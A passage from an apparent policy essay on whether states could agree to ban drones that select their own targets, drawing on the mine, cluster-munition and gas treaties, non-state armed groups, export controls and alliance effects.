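Still, the command could make a ban harder to agree on. Scharre and Lamberth note that states find it easier to give up a new weapon before their armed forces depend on it and it has advocates inside the bureaucracy. The memo orders the services to create robotics career fields. If the schedule holds, officers will be building careers and budgets around autonomous warfare more than a year before the UN experts' mandate ends in 2028.

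A central command could also help enforce a ban if the United States ever accepted one. Leaders found it easier to restrain the use of gas than of bombs because they could keep gas in central stores, away from junior officers. A single headquarters could similarly control which software the military's drones run. But the small units that fly most drones would need to change settings quickly in combat, so headquarters would have looser control over the software than leaders had over gas.

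### Groups that sign nothing

Most arms treaties are open only to states. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that even the most successful bans, those on chemical and biological weapons, have failed to stop rogue regimes and terrorists. In 1995 members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people. Landmine Monitor's latest report found new use of mines by armed groups in 12 countries, including Colombia, Mali and Pakistan.

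The law of war also binds organised armed groups that fight in civil wars, though many ignore it. More than 50 groups have gone further by signing a pledge against anti-personnel mines drawn up by Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation. A group may have good reason to keep such a promise if it wants foreign recognition or controls territory whose residents step on its mines, but neither reason applies to a small terrorist cell.

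Governments can try to keep the equipment from such groups. Since 1985 the Australia Group, an informal arrangement between exporting countries, has restricted the sale of materials for chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly largely because they are so difficult to build. Export controls are much less suited to drones. Scharre and Lamberth report that the rapid spread of uncrewed aircraft has already strained the Missile Technology Control Regime, which covers large drones as well as missiles. Groups can assemble smaller drones from civilian parts.

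Such groups are a reason to develop defences against drones, but a weak argument against a ban between states. An army can shoot down a terrorist's drone without having drones that select their own targets, and no government treats Aum Shinrikyo's attack as a reason to bring back nerve gas. A ban would also leave fewer finished drones for such groups to capture or buy.

### A ban without the major powers

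The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and a ban on drones that select their own targets might also have to start without them. It would do almost nothing for soldiers on the front in Ukraine unless Russia or Ukraine joined. It would matter most to the countries that accepted it and the people living there.

Joining a drone treaty would be cheaper and easier than joining the mine treaty, because members would mostly be giving up weapons they had not yet bought, whereas members of the mine treaty had to destroy mines they already owned. If the drone treaty also banned production and export, factories in member countries could no longer make such drones for anyone, but customers could still turn to suppliers outside the treaty, probably including Turkey.

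A ban can also influence governments that don't join it. In 2014 the United States pledged not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. It also changed its policy on cluster munitions because of a convention it has never joined. But that influence is easy to reverse. President Trump cancelled the mine pledge in 2020, and President Biden approved supplying anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024.

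In the game, a state whose rival has already deployed gains 1 by deploying too, so disapproval would change its decision only if allies and trading partners imposed a penalty of more than 1. A country that depends on treaty members for weapons or money might face a penalty that large, but a great power probably wouldn't.

The effects would reach alliances sooner. According to the Swedish study, Finland's return to mines is likely to cause particular difficulties for its military cooperation with Sweden, which remains in the mine treaty and interprets it strictly. If Germany joined a drone treaty and the United States did not, German officers in a joint headquarters would need to know whether they could give a location to an American unit that planned to send a search-and-strike drone there. The Americans might then keep a person in control of some attacks simply so that their allies could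 take part.

Negotiators would also have to decide what a member may do if its enemy uses the banned drones first. The mine treaty binds its members whatever their enemies do, and because it allows no reservations, Finland could only stay or leave. A right to retaliate in kind, like the one many states reserved under the 1925 gas protocol, might persuade countries that border Russia to join, but they would then insist on keeping the target-selection software ready to switch on.
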